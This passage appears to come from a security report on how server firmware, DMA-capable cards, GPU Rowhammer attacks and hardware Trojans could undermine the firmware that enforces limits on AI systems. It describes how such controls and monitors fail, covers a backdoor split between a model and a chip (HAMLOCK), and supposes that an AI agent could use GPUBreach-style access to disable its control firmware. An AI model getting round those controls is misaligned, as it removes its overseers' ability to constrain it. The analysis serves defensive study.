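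The hash leak became public in 2013 and persists because the IPMI 2.0 specification requires the exchange that causes it. Manufacturers can't patch it and still follow the specification, but owners can prevent it by turning IPMI off. Kerner relays advice to prefer Redfish, the newer management standard. Replacing IPMI with Redfish removes the hash leak, but the MegaRAC flaw was in a Redfish interface.

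### One error in shared boot code

Kerner reports that flaws in OpenBMC affect Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField cards because both use its code. Boot firmware also relies on shared code. Most of it derives from EDK II, an open-source project run by the TianoCore community. Specialist firms such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix adapt EDK II and supply the result to server manufacturers.

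In October 2026 TianoCore disclosed CVE-2026-97631, an error that had been in EDK II for 16 years. It affects network boot, in which a machine fetches its starting program over the network. The boot firmware reserves a fixed area of memory for error messages that arrive over the network during this process, but doesn't properly check that each message fits. TianoCore rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

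An attacker who succeeds can run code at the processor's highest privilege level before the operating system loads. TecnoAndroid's *Firmware UEFI, falla nascosta da 16 anni espone i server* explains that secure boot doesn't prevent this because the faulty driver is legitimate, may be part of a signed image, and is already running when the message arrives. Infobae, a news site, reports that the attack can also defeat the checks a machine uses to prove its integrity to a remote server. The attacker's code runs only once, but it can install other code that runs at every start.

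The attack requires narrower conditions than headlines about most of the world's servers suggest. The message has to arrive while the machine is booting from the network, so a server that always starts from its own disk isn't exposed in this way. TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* quotes Jesse Michael of Eclypsium, another firmware security company, as saying that an attacker must guess specific memory addresses and so tailor the attack to each model, version and configuration. A less precise attempt may only crash the machine. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported no sign of attacks at the time.

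The repair is a small code change with no keys to replace, but several organizations have to act before it reaches a server. TianoCore corrects EDK II, each firmware firm merges the correction into its own version, each server manufacturer builds and tests an update for each model, and whoever runs the machine installs it. A server's owner can't install TianoCore's corrected code directly, because it won't run on a particular board without the manufacturer's additions.

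Matrosov, by then at Anthropic, and Dan Holmes of Google had discovered the flaw together and planned to disclose it in January 2027, to give manufacturers time to prepare. But according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*, AMI published a proposed fix in September 2026, which showed any reader where the error was. TianoCore merged the fix on 15 October and issued its public warning a week later.

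Intel said it had found no vulnerable products among those it still supports, but that motherboard manufacturers may have put the component in their own firmware. Arm said the flaw didn't directly affect its products. A server with an Intel or Arm processor could still be vulnerable, because its boot firmware comes from someone else. AMD, AMI, Phoenix, Microsoft and Amazon hadn't answered reporters' questions. At the end of October, Clubic named no server manufacturer that had released corrected firmware, and warned that machines without manufacturer support may never receive any.

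CERT/CC described a group of earlier flaws, known as PixieFail, that had spread the same way, through the same EDK II network code, which many manufacturers had adopted unchanged. Researchers then tested that code with large amounts of malformed input but evidently missed this error. heise online's *BIOS security vulnerability* reports that a 2025 flaw in AMI's boot code left several Dell PowerEdge servers open to attack, and that Dell issued the patches.

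Finding out who is affected by a firmware flaw can take months. CERT/CC notified AMI on 8 April about flaws in a UEFI command tool (Sarvepalli, 2026). AMI confirmed one of the three flaws the next day, but its status for the other two was still "unknown" in CERT/CC's entry as updated on 8 September.

### What one tenant can leave for the next

Renting a server adds a risk because earlier customers have had full control of the machine. In 2019 Eclypsium tested what an earlier customer could leave behind, and named the result Cloudborne. It rented a bare-metal server (a whole physical machine) from IBM's SoftLayer cloud service, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC's firmware, added a BMC user account, and returned the server. When it rented the same machine again, IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the altered firmware.

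Erasing a server's disks and accounts may not return it to a known state, because the BMC's firmware is in a separate memory chip that disk erasure doesn't touch. Eclypsium tested one provider and planted nothing malicious, so the experiment shows only that an attack was possible. The risk was still serious because the next tenant would have had no ordinary way to detect the changed firmware.

IBM responded by promising to reinstall the factory BMC firmware between customers, even on machines that already reported the current version, and to erase the BMC's logs and replace its passwords. Reinstalling regardless of the reported version is important because iLOBleed could fake an upgrade. According to Moore's slides, bare-metal providers also disable the internal KCS channel, which makes it harder for a tenant to reach the BMC from the server. IBM's promise applied only to IBM, so a developer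 who rents from another provider needs to ask whether it takes the same steps.

### Isolation and patching on a rented server

Many data-centre engineers would say the industry already knows how to contain these risks: put BMCs on a separate management network that only administrators can reach, and install updates promptly. runZero recommends both. The advice is sound, and a well-isolated BMC wouldn't have appeared in Moore's internet figures. A large cloud company probably isolates and updates its BMCs better than most firms that run their own servers.

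Isolation protects the BMC against attacks from the network, but not against attacks through the internal channel from the operating system. Moore describes a third route, through other components inside the machine, such as a power supply or network card, which exchange messages with the BMC over a shared, unauthenticated internal connection.

The network separation can be weaker than it looks on a diagram. On many servers, the BMC shares a physical network port with the main system because the board's designer chose that arrangement years earlier. Kerner reports that after a configuration reset, such a BMC may get an address on whatever network the cable connects to. Moore's internal sample suggests that many companies consider a BMC isolated enough if it is on their own network.

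The Supermicro case shows that an owner can install a fix promptly and still be exposed. More often, a fix exists but the owner doesn't install it. Ars Technica notes that HP had patched the flaw behind the attacks on its BMCs four years earlier, but the compromised machines had never received the patch.

On a rented server, the hosting company controls nearly all of these measures. It runs the management network, holds the BMC's administrator account and decides when to install BMC and boot firmware. The renter controls the operating system and what runs on it, which is enough to apply some fixes. For example, OVHcloud's *Mitigate the Downfall Vulnerability on a Dedicated Server* tells the company's customers how to load corrected processor microcode each time the operating system starts. This works because the processor accepts such updates from the operating system. Boot firmware and BMC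 updates usually need access that a hosting company has good reason to withhold, since letting customers rewrite the BMC would recreate the Cloudborne problem.

The EDK II flaw showed that a renter may be able to do little to protect a server. On 28 October the German hosting company Hetzner said it was investigating whether its machines were affected, and advised customers not to restart those that use network boot until further notice. Administrators can protect a server by turning off network boot, but hosting companies use it to install and rescue machines remotely, so a renter may need it.

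A developer can still learn a lot by asking the hosting provider whether the BMC has its own network port, whether the internal channel from the operating system to the BMC is off, and who rewrites the BMC's firmware between tenants. The most revealing question is whether they write directly to the memory chip or have the BMC update itself, because an altered BMC can falsely report a successful update. If the provider can't answer, the developer has no evidence that the machine beneath its control firmware is still as the manufacturer shipped it.

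## Devices that reach memory without the processor

The rented server's network card, the DPU, has direct memory access (DMA), so it can read and change main memory without the main processor handling each transfer. Accelerators, storage controllers and ordinary network cards have DMA too, and a modern server would be far slower without it.

### How a card moves its own data

To receive data from the network, the card and the processor divide the work roughly like this:

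1. The driver, the part of the operating system that manages the card, sets aside an area of memory called a buffer.
2. The driver writes the buffer's address and length into a list that the card can read.
3. When data arrives, the card writes it into the buffer while the processor does other work.
4. The card marks the buffer as full and signals the processor, and the driver collects the data.

Sending works the same way, except that the card reads from the buffer. *Thunderclap*, a 2019 study of malicious devices by Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, estimates that a card running at 40 gigabits a second might need about 100 million transfers a second in each direction. A processor core running at 3 GHz would have about 30 clock cycles for each transfer, which is less time than one read from main memory usually takes.

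In step 3, the card's firmware determines which address the card writes to. The card should use the address from the list, but on a machine with no further protection it can write to any other. The hardware that keeps programs out of each other's memory, like the limit register in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, checks only the processor's requests. If the card overwrites one of the control firmware's limits, the processor executes no instruction for that hardware to check.

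### What an IOMMU limits

An IOMMU is a hardware unit between devices and main memory that restricts which addresses each device may reach. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions that work in broadly similar ways. The operating system can give the IOMMU a separate table for each device. Each entry covers one page of memory, usually 4 KiB. It maps the address the device uses to the page's real location and records whether the device may read the page, write to it or both.

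When the card makes a request, the IOMMU looks up the address in the card's table. If it finds an entry that permits the request, it replaces the address with the real memory location and lets the transfer proceed. Otherwise it blocks the request. The driver adds an entry before it gives the card a buffer, and should remove the entry when the card has finished.

Suppose the rented server has 1,000 GB of main memory and its DPU needs 2 GB of it for buffers. Without an IOMMU, the DPU can reach all 1,000 GB, including the operating system, the control firmware with its limits, and perhaps an AI model. With an IOMMU whose table covers only the buffers, the DPU can reach only those 2 GB.

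The ratio is a poor guide to the possible harm, because a limit may occupy only a few bytes and a table that allows access to one page too many could expose it. The 2 GB of buffers also remain accessible however strict the table is. If a user's question passes through them unencrypted, a compromised DPU can change it there. A model file may pass through them too, since NVIDIA offers software that makes networked storage look like a local drive to the server while the DPU fetches the data.

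Tables that grant devices narrow access to memory also slow transfers. Covering two gigabytes in 4 KiB pages takes nearly 490,000 entries, but one IOMMU that Markettos and colleagues mention could cache only the 64 most recent. Pages of 2 MiB would reduce the table to about a thousand entries, but each entry would expose a larger block of memory. Throughput can also fall by as much as 80% on demanding workloads if the operating system waits for the cache to drop each old entry before reusing the memory.

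This loss of speed may explain why some operating systems left the IOMMU off. It is probably worse for accelerators, because graphics processors use memory in a more scattered pattern than network cards do. Some researchers have proposed removing the IOMMU from machines with many accelerators. AI data centres pay a great deal for speed, so they have a strong reason to loosen this protection.

### What Thunderclap found on delivered machines

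The Thunderclap team, from the University of Cambridge, Rice University and the research institute SRI International, tested how well operating systems used their IOMMUs. Earlier attack tools had mostly just tried to read memory, and a basic IOMMU stopped them. The team instead built a fake network card that worked like a real one, so that the operating system would load a driver for it and give it buffers. The card represented either a malicious device that someone plugs in or a genuine card with altered firmware.

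The researchers surveyed widely used operating systems, switching the IOMMU on themselves where the system supported it but left it off:

| Operating system | On by default? | What a device could reach with it on |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, and 10 Home and Pro | No, and Windows offered no way to use it | All memory stayed open |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | No, it came with an optional security feature | Nearly all memory outside a small protected area |
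| macOS | Yes | Any memory opened to any device |
| Linux (Ubuntu, Fedora and Red Hat) | No | Its own buffers and whatever shared their pages |
| FreeBSD | No | Its own buffers and some of the kernel's control data |

The Red Hat version left the IOMMU off by default, even though it had passed a security evaluation under the international Common Criteria scheme.

On macOS, all devices shared one table, so the fake card could read private network traffic that the computer's own network card was handling. The devices were not isolated from each other because Apple's design treated memory opened to one device as safe to open to all.

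Linux gave each device its own IOMMU table, but the IOMMU can only give a device access to whole pages of memory, and Linux's packet buffers could be half a page long. A device given access to one of these buffers could therefore also reach the other half of the page, which sometimes contained unrelated kernel data.

A second weakness in Linux was more serious. PCI Express, the standard connection for cards inside a computer, lets some devices translate addresses themselves to save time. On machines that supported this feature, Linux allowed it for any device that offered it, and the IOMMU then let the device's requests through without checking them. The fake card therefore got unrestricted access to memory even with the IOMMU on.

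The team had begun reporting its findings to manufacturers in 2016. *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (2019), the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, lists their responses. Apple fixed the specific flaw that had given the card administrator rights on macOS. Microsoft introduced Kernel DMA Protection for new laptops with Windows 10 version 1803 or later. It turned on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt, a fast external connector, but not for PCI Express cards. The feature needed support from the boot firmware, so older laptops stayed exposed. Intel changed Linux to turn on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt devices and disable the translation feature that had bypassed it. The FreeBSD Project replied that malicious devices were not among the threats it defended against.

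The Windows and Linux changes mainly defended against devices plugged into a laptop. A DPU is an internal card, so Microsoft's change would not have restricted it. The survey covers operating systems released before 2019, so it doesn't show what a current server does by default, but its distinction between having an IOMMU and using it well still applies. A buyer who asked only whether a machine had DMA protection would have been satisfied with a computer that had Fedora 25 and a suitable processor. The buyer also needed to ask whether the protection was switched on and how much memory each device could reach.

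Many devices can use DMA during startup before the operating system has set up the IOMMU, so the boot firmware has to protect memory until then. OffSeq's *New UEFI Flaw Enables Early-Boot DMA Attacks* describes a failure at this stage on motherboards from ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so the flaw is less of a worry in a guarded data centre than in a branch office.

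### The DPU as guard and as route in

NVIDIA sells its BlueField DPUs partly as a security product. The card runs its security software separately from the server, so the software can keep working after an attacker has taken over the server's operating system. NVIDIA says attackers therefore cannot tamper with or bypass the policies that BlueField enforces. The separation is an advantage over security software that runs on the main processor, but NVIDIA's argument is about an attacker who starts on the server and doesn't cover one who has taken over the card.

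*Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, which Lyakhov and Michael presented at the CanSecWest security conference in 2026, describes an attack that starts from the card. Both researchers work for Eclypsium, the firmware security company behind the Cloudborne experiment. They bypassed secure boot on the BlueField-3 and used this to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that takes hold as the card starts. They then showed that the DPU could mount a DMA attack on the server.

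The researchers bypassed the signature check on the card. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes this check as a security gate, so a server's owner could reasonably assume that the card was running only approved code. The conference abstract doesn't describe how the bypass works, what access an attacker needs first, or how the researchers had configured the server's IOMMU. It is evidence that a DPU can attack its server in at least one configuration, but not that BlueField-3 servers are generally vulnerable.

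NVIDIA's DOCA Argus tool makes it harder to keep the IOMMU table restrictive. Argus runs on the DPU and looks for signs of an intrusion by reading parts of the server's memory through DMA. NVIDIA says that Argus locates the kernel's data structures and extracts information about running programs. A DPU restricted to 2 GB of network buffers couldn't do that, so a data centre that wants this monitoring has to give the DPU access to more of the server's memory.

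Read-only access might be a good middle ground. IOMMU tables record read and write permission separately, and a tool that only inspects memory presumably doesn't need to write to it. A compromised card could still copy secrets out of the memory it can read, but it couldn't use that access to alter a limit or a model. The developer would have to ask the data centre whether the card's permissions are set this way.

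The customer also has to change the default settings to protect the card from the server. NVIDIA's *DPU Mode Installation* says that a BlueField card ships configured to treat its server as trusted, so the customer has to disable one of the server's routes into the card during installation. If an earlier tenant controlled the server before anyone did this, the next tenant has reason to worry about the card as well as the BMC.

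### Eclypsium's demonstration on an AI model

In October 2026 Eclypsium demonstrated that access to memory could be used to change an AI model's answers. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, its researchers described altering a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. The altered model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers said the user would notice nothing.

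An attacker who controls a machine's data processing unit (DPU) can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The boundary between the DPU and that memory failed, and it was wrong to assume that the DPU would access only what its job required. The researchers used an NVIDIA platform but said that other manufacturers' hardware could be open to the same attack.

The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. A well-isolated management network would make that access hard to get, although an attacker could get in through the BMC flaws that Moore disclosed. The report doesn't identify the settings, so it can't be used to estimate how many AI servers have them off.

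It also leaves open which memory the researchers changed. "The machine's memory" could mean the server's main memory or the separate memory on the accelerators, and Eclypsium doesn't appear to have published a technical account that settles the matter. The difference affects which protection would have worked:

- A running model's weights are usually in the accelerators' memory. A change to a copy in main memory would alter the answers only if the accelerators loaded or read the weights from there afterwards. The attacker could also change the software that runs the model. The server's IOMMU can block either change.
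- Many AI servers let network cards write directly to the accelerators' memory, to avoid a detour through main memory. Depending on how the server's internal switches are set, this traffic may not pass through the IOMMU at all, so a tight table for main memory wouldn't necessarily help.

An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know. The spokesperson said strong memory access protections can block this route, and added that NVIDIA welcomed working with Eclypsium on the research. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist, but said their effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used".

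CNN also asked two independent hardware security experts to review the findings, and both considered them credible. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks and that he saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, described a fairly general route for attacking modern infrastructure and said solutions had to start much deeper in the machine.

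NVIDIA and FitzPatrick agree that the method is old, which makes the demonstration easier to believe. If the Thunderclap results are right, a card with open access to memory should be able to change a model stored there. But NVIDIA's reply is mostly about whether a protection exists. A developer who rents a server needs to know whether the protection is on in that server, and the reply can't establish that.

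Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result, because it advertises a product that looks for altered firmware in AI data centres (*Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, 2026). It has also announced that it joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). The experts' review reduces the concern about bias, but the report doesn't mention either of them repeating the attack. Until someone does, the result is good evidence that the attack can work, but weak evidence about how often it would.

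### Why earlier checks miss a later change

Many developers check a model file before they use it. They calculate a hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the value for the approved version. They may also filter users' questions for attempts to manipulate the model. Neither check would have caught a change like Eclypsium's:

1. The file on disk matches its hash.
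2. The server loads the weights from the file into memory.
3. The DPU changes some of the weights in memory.
4. A user asks about chest pain, and the filter correctly finds nothing wrong with the question.
5. The model calculates its answer from the changed weights.

The hash still matches the file on disk, but the model is no longer using that version. Markettos and colleagues point out a similar problem with network data. A device that keeps access to a packet after the firewall has approved it can change the sender's address.

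A filter on the model's answers has a better chance of catching the tampering because it runs after the change. It would probably catch nonsense or abuse, but it would need medical knowledge to flag an ordinary sentence like "stay at home and rest" as wrong. The developer could also ask the model a fixed set of test questions every hour. That might reveal broad damage to the weights, but an attacker who had altered only the answers about Taiwan could easily escape detection.

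Hashing the weights again while they are in memory addresses the problem more directly. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 140 GB. At 2 GB a second, a full check would take 70 seconds, longer than Eclypsium's attack. Using several processor cores would shorten the check, but the server would still have to repeat it while the model ran, and an attacker could restore the original weights before each check. The checking program is also in memory, where a DPU with unrestricted access could change it to report a match every time.

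Moving the check to the DPU puts it out of reach of an attacker on the server. NVIDIA describes Argus's hash checks as covering programs and libraries, but doesn't mention weights. NVIDIA's newer Sentry monitor for AI agents can also run on BlueField cards, according to NDTV's *Amid AI Agents Going Rogue, Nvidia Launches New Security 'Kill Switch'*. Neither tool is reliable if an attacker has taken over the card it runs on.

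Restarting the model from a clean file removes the altered weights, but a compromised DPU can alter the new copy within a minute. If the weights or the software that runs the model are in main memory, a restrictive IOMMU table is a better defence than more frequent hashing, because it blocks the change before the model can give a wrong answer.

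## Chips that fail to do what their specification says

Control firmware depends on the parts beneath it behaving as specified. An IOMMU, for example, can stop a network card from overwriting a model's weights, but it can't protect the weights if the memory chips that hold them let them change without a write. Parts can fail to behave as specified because of physical effects inside a chip, deliberate alteration, or a safeguard that the manufacturer built badly.

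### How one row of memory disturbs another

A server's main memory and the separate memory on its accelerators are both DRAM. A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, with the capacitors arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the machine refreshes every row many times a second.

The chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it, and each activation slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip, an effect called Rowhammer.

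The program never accesses the row that changes. Memory protection doesn't prevent the change because it checks which addresses a program uses, and this program is allowed to use every address it accesses. The physical separation between rows fails, and stored data can change without anything writing to it, contrary to what the protection assumes.

Rowhammer has become easier to cause as manufacturers have packed memory more densely. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite earlier tests in which the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. On the graphics card they attacked, it took as few as about 12,300 activations within a 23-millisecond refresh period. Many memory chips now try to detect rows that are activated unusually often and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found access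 patterns that evade this defence.

### One flipped bit in a weight of 0.5

Many AI models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For ordinary values, the number is:

> ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of zero and an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Other flips do much less:

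| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

A model multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the products, so the product from a weight that is 65,536 times too large can outweigh all the others in the sum. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and most trained weights are well inside that range. The dangerous flips are therefore from 0 to 1, as were six of the eight that Lin and colleagues found.

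The experiment used three NVIDIA cards with memory error correction turned off. The eight flips occurred in four banks (sections of a memory chip) of an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. An A100 data-centre card and an RTX 3080 laptop card showed none. The attacker and the victim took turns running programs on the same card.

The team then used four of the flips against five image-recognition models. Two flips landed on the top exponent bit and reduced every model's accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less. The other two landed in the fraction and barely changed it. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, but an average of eight attempts was enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy. With 32-bit weights, none of the flips landed on the top exponent bit.

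Hourly test questions would catch damage this broad, so GPUHammer is better evidence of sabotage than of the subtle manipulation that Eclypsium demonstrated.

### From a wrong weight to the whole server

Three studies published in April 2026 describe attacks on the graphics card's page tables instead of on a model. Page tables record which parts of memory each program may access, and the card stores them in the same memory as users' data. Flipping the right bit can let a program edit its own permissions.

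In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards. They found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s but on none of eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards, which they list as having a different type of memory. The vulnerable cards averaged 129 flips per bank. On one card, their method produced 379 flips in four banks, while the older GPUHammer code produced 11.

The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, although all 16 were the same model. Testing one card is therefore a poor way to predict how many flips another will have.

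The GDDRHammer attack gave an ordinary user's program access to all of the server's main memory in 63 seconds on average, once a usable bit flip had been found. The graphics cards averaged 4.65 flips an hour, and about 9% were usable, which works out to more than two hours of searching for each usable flip.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and found more than 1,100 bit flips. A press account quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) gives the exact number as 1,171 and reports another 202 on an "RTX 6000". Tom's Hardware identifies the second card as an RTX A6000, which is a different card from the RTX 6000 Ada, on which Hu and colleagues found no flips.

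Both attacks reached main memory only with the IOMMU off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that worked with it on and gave the researchers a root shell, a command line with full control of the operating system. The IOMMU let the card write only to the memory it was allowed to use, but that memory included data that the card's driver trusted. The researchers corrupted this data to make the driver, which runs with the operating system's full rights, write where it shouldn't. This worked because the driver's developers had assumed that the card would always write valid data.

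The GPUBreach team also copied secret keys and a language model's weights from the card's memory. In another test, the team cut image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in a mathematics library on the card. The weights were untouched, so a check that hashed them in memory would not have detected the change.

### Error correction and how GPUThor defeated it

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors. On these workstation cards, it can repair one flipped bit or detect two in each block of data, which is probably 16 bytes long.

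NVIDIA recommended ECC as the defence after GPUHammer, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards* (Hellstrom, 2025) reports that NVIDIA pointed out in its notice that ECC had been off on the card in that experiment, and that the company's newer Hopper and Blackwell cards have ECC built into the memory chips and turned on by default.

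On the older cards, ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests, and it takes up about 6.5% of the memory. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers renting out such cards with ECC off by default. When they told NVIDIA about their attack in November 2025, the company replied that it might update its notice.

A later attack defeated ECC. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) tested four workstation cards and found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with 16 in the original GPUHammer experiment. ECC could have repaired most of them, because most were alone in their block. But with so many flips, some blocks had more than one; there were 387 cases of two flips in a block and two cases of three. When three bits in a block flip, the hardware may "correct" the wrong bit and report no error.

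The team could turn ECC on only for the RTX A6000, because the other cards were in a cloud service that didn't offer the option. With ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the card until someone reset it. The researchers also gained full control of the operating system. Contrary to what had been assumed, programs could still use the wrong data after the card detected an error, because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds.

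NVIDIA issued a notice about GPUThor on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with IOMMU isolation. OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, relayed the guidance to its members and warns that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update won't fully fix the problem.

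The new advice may still be too optimistic. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the card to the rest of the server. But GPUThor assumed that the IOMMU was on, as GPUBreach had. The protection may depend heavily on what "properly configured" means, and a customer needs NVIDIA or the server's manufacturer to specify that.

The five studies compare as follows:

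| Study | Cards with flips | Flips found | What the attack reached | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | One RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks | Another program's model weights | Off | Not tested |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | 129 per bank on average | All main memory | Off | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | All main memory | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 per bank | Root shell | Off | On |
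| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 4,548 to 23,597 per bank with ECC off | Root shell on the A6000 | On | On |

All the cards with flips belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation and use GDDR6 memory. Large AI data centres mostly use accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). None of these teams has shown a flip on HBM, but that is weak evidence that HBM is safe. The only HBM card in the five studies was the A100 in the GPUHammer experiment, and that attack was far weaker than GPUThor. Lin and colleagues also note that the A100's built-in error correction could have hidden single flips.

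An attacker also has to be able to run programs on the card. If a developer rents a whole server, no other customer can run programs on its cards, but the AI system might be able to. An AI agent that is allowed to write and run its own graphics-card programs has the access that the GPUBreach attack needs to begin. If the attack succeeded, the agent would have full control of the operating system and could change or stop any control firmware that relies on the operating system for protection. None of the five studies tested whether an AI system could carry out such an attack by itself.

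### A backdoor divided between a model and a chip

A hardware Trojan is a circuit that someone adds or alters so that a chip misbehaves under chosen conditions. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a Trojan if its condition is rare. For example, if a Trojan waits for one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

*HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a Trojan for AI chips, the Hardware-Model Logically Combined Attack, developed by researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida. To create an ordinary backdoor, someone trains a model to give a wrong answer whenever its input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square in an image. The whole backdoor is in the weights, so a tool that examines the model may find it.

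HAMLOCK splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker changes the weights of at most three of the model's neurons so that they give unusually high values when the trigger appears, but the model on its own still classifies the image correctly. When a circuit in the chip detects those high values, another circuit adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen answer, so that answer gets the highest score.

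Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports the results on four sets of test images:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Triggered images, altered chip, simplest version | All misclassified |
| Triggered images, altered chip, version using several neurons | Mid-90s per cent misclassified |
| Triggered images, altered model without the altered chip | Under 1% sent to the wrong class |
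| Normal images | Accuracy at most a few percentage points lower |

The circuits added at most about 0.1% to the chip's area. The extra power use was similarly small on two of the three chip designs. On the third, it was about 1% for the simplest version of the circuit and a few percent for the version using several neurons. Differences this small are hard to tell from normal variation between chips.

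Two tools for detecting backdoors in models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found nothing. They look for a trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer, but this model gives right answers until it runs on the altered chip. Retraining the model and removing little-used parts of it didn't remove the backdoor. All these methods relied on the false assumption that a model that is safe on a test machine will also be safe on the chip that finally runs it.

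HAMLOCK makes the strong assumption that the attacker can influence both the model and the chip. The attacker needs access to the chip's design or manufacture, and needs to know the model's weights and how they are arranged on the chip. In the paper's scenario, a customer sends a model to an outside manufacturer and receives a chip that runs it, so the manufacturer has both.

This is plausible for the warehouse robot, if its developer orders a custom vision chip. It is much less plausible for the rented server, because a company that makes general-purpose accelerators doesn't normally see its customers' weights before it sells the chips. The robot's developer could also compare the weights on the finished chip with the ones it sent, if the manufacturer provides a trustworthy way to read them. An exact comparison would reveal even a small change to three neurons.

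The experiments covered only image classifiers. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that he expects the method to work on language models too, and that his group is working on it. He suggested checking finished chips for malicious circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. Monitoring seems more practical for a customer, but it has to run on hardware the attacker hasn't altered.

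### What checks before manufacture can catch

Chip designers describe a chip in a form of source code before a factory makes it. They can simulate this design with chosen inputs, or use formal methods to prove that it has a stated property for all inputs. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys these checks and applies them to NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published.

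Hasan and colleagues examined the block of the NVDLA accelerator that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. They used AI tools to write tests and ran them in a simulator. Out of 31 requests, the block forwarded 30 without checking whether the sender had permission. It also accepted the remaining request, which was for an unused address.

That result doesn't prove that a real product is vulnerable, because the surrounding chip may filter requests before they reach the block. Hasan and colleagues expressly limit their conclusion to the block they tested. Whoever builds the block into a larger chip has to make sure that the chip does this filtering.

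Checks before manufacture are good at finding this kind of omission, and fixing it at that stage costs far less than changing a finished chip. They could also find a Trojan that is already in the design. HAMLOCK's extra circuit changes the model's scores, so it would violate a formal requirement that the scores match the specified calculation. But someone has to write that requirement and apply it to the part of the design that contains the Trojan.

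A check on the design can't detect a circuit that someone adds at the factory. It also can't rule out Rowhammer, since the source code of a memory controller doesn't describe how charge leaks between capacitors. Most AI developers couldn't run such checks anyway, because they never receive the source code of the chips they buy.

### Altered chips outside the laboratory

Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a case in which an attacker added a Trojan to a chip during manufacture and used it against a customer. Researchers have built many Trojans to show that they are possible. The confirmed cases outside laboratories involve other kinds of tampering:

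- A US Senate committee reported in 2012 that it had found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the defence supply chain. These were mostly old or inferior parts sold as new, and the motive was profit.
- An internal NSA document published in 2014 describes staff intercepting network equipment in the post, installing surveillance implants and sending it on to the buyer.
- In September 2024, pagers that Israel had arranged to have built with hidden explosives blew up across Lebanon. The attackers had altered the devices before delivery, but the harm didn't come from a malicious chip.

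These cases show that governments have altered equipment before it reached its users, and that buyers have often failed to notice fake parts. They don't show how common chip Trojans are. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that chip Trojans are rare, because they are designed to stay hidden.

The best-known alleged case is disputed. In October 2018, *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley in Bloomberg Businessweek, reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for subcontractors in China to add tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards. The chips could reportedly communicate with the BMC, and the boards had reportedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The reporters relied on 17 unnamed sources.

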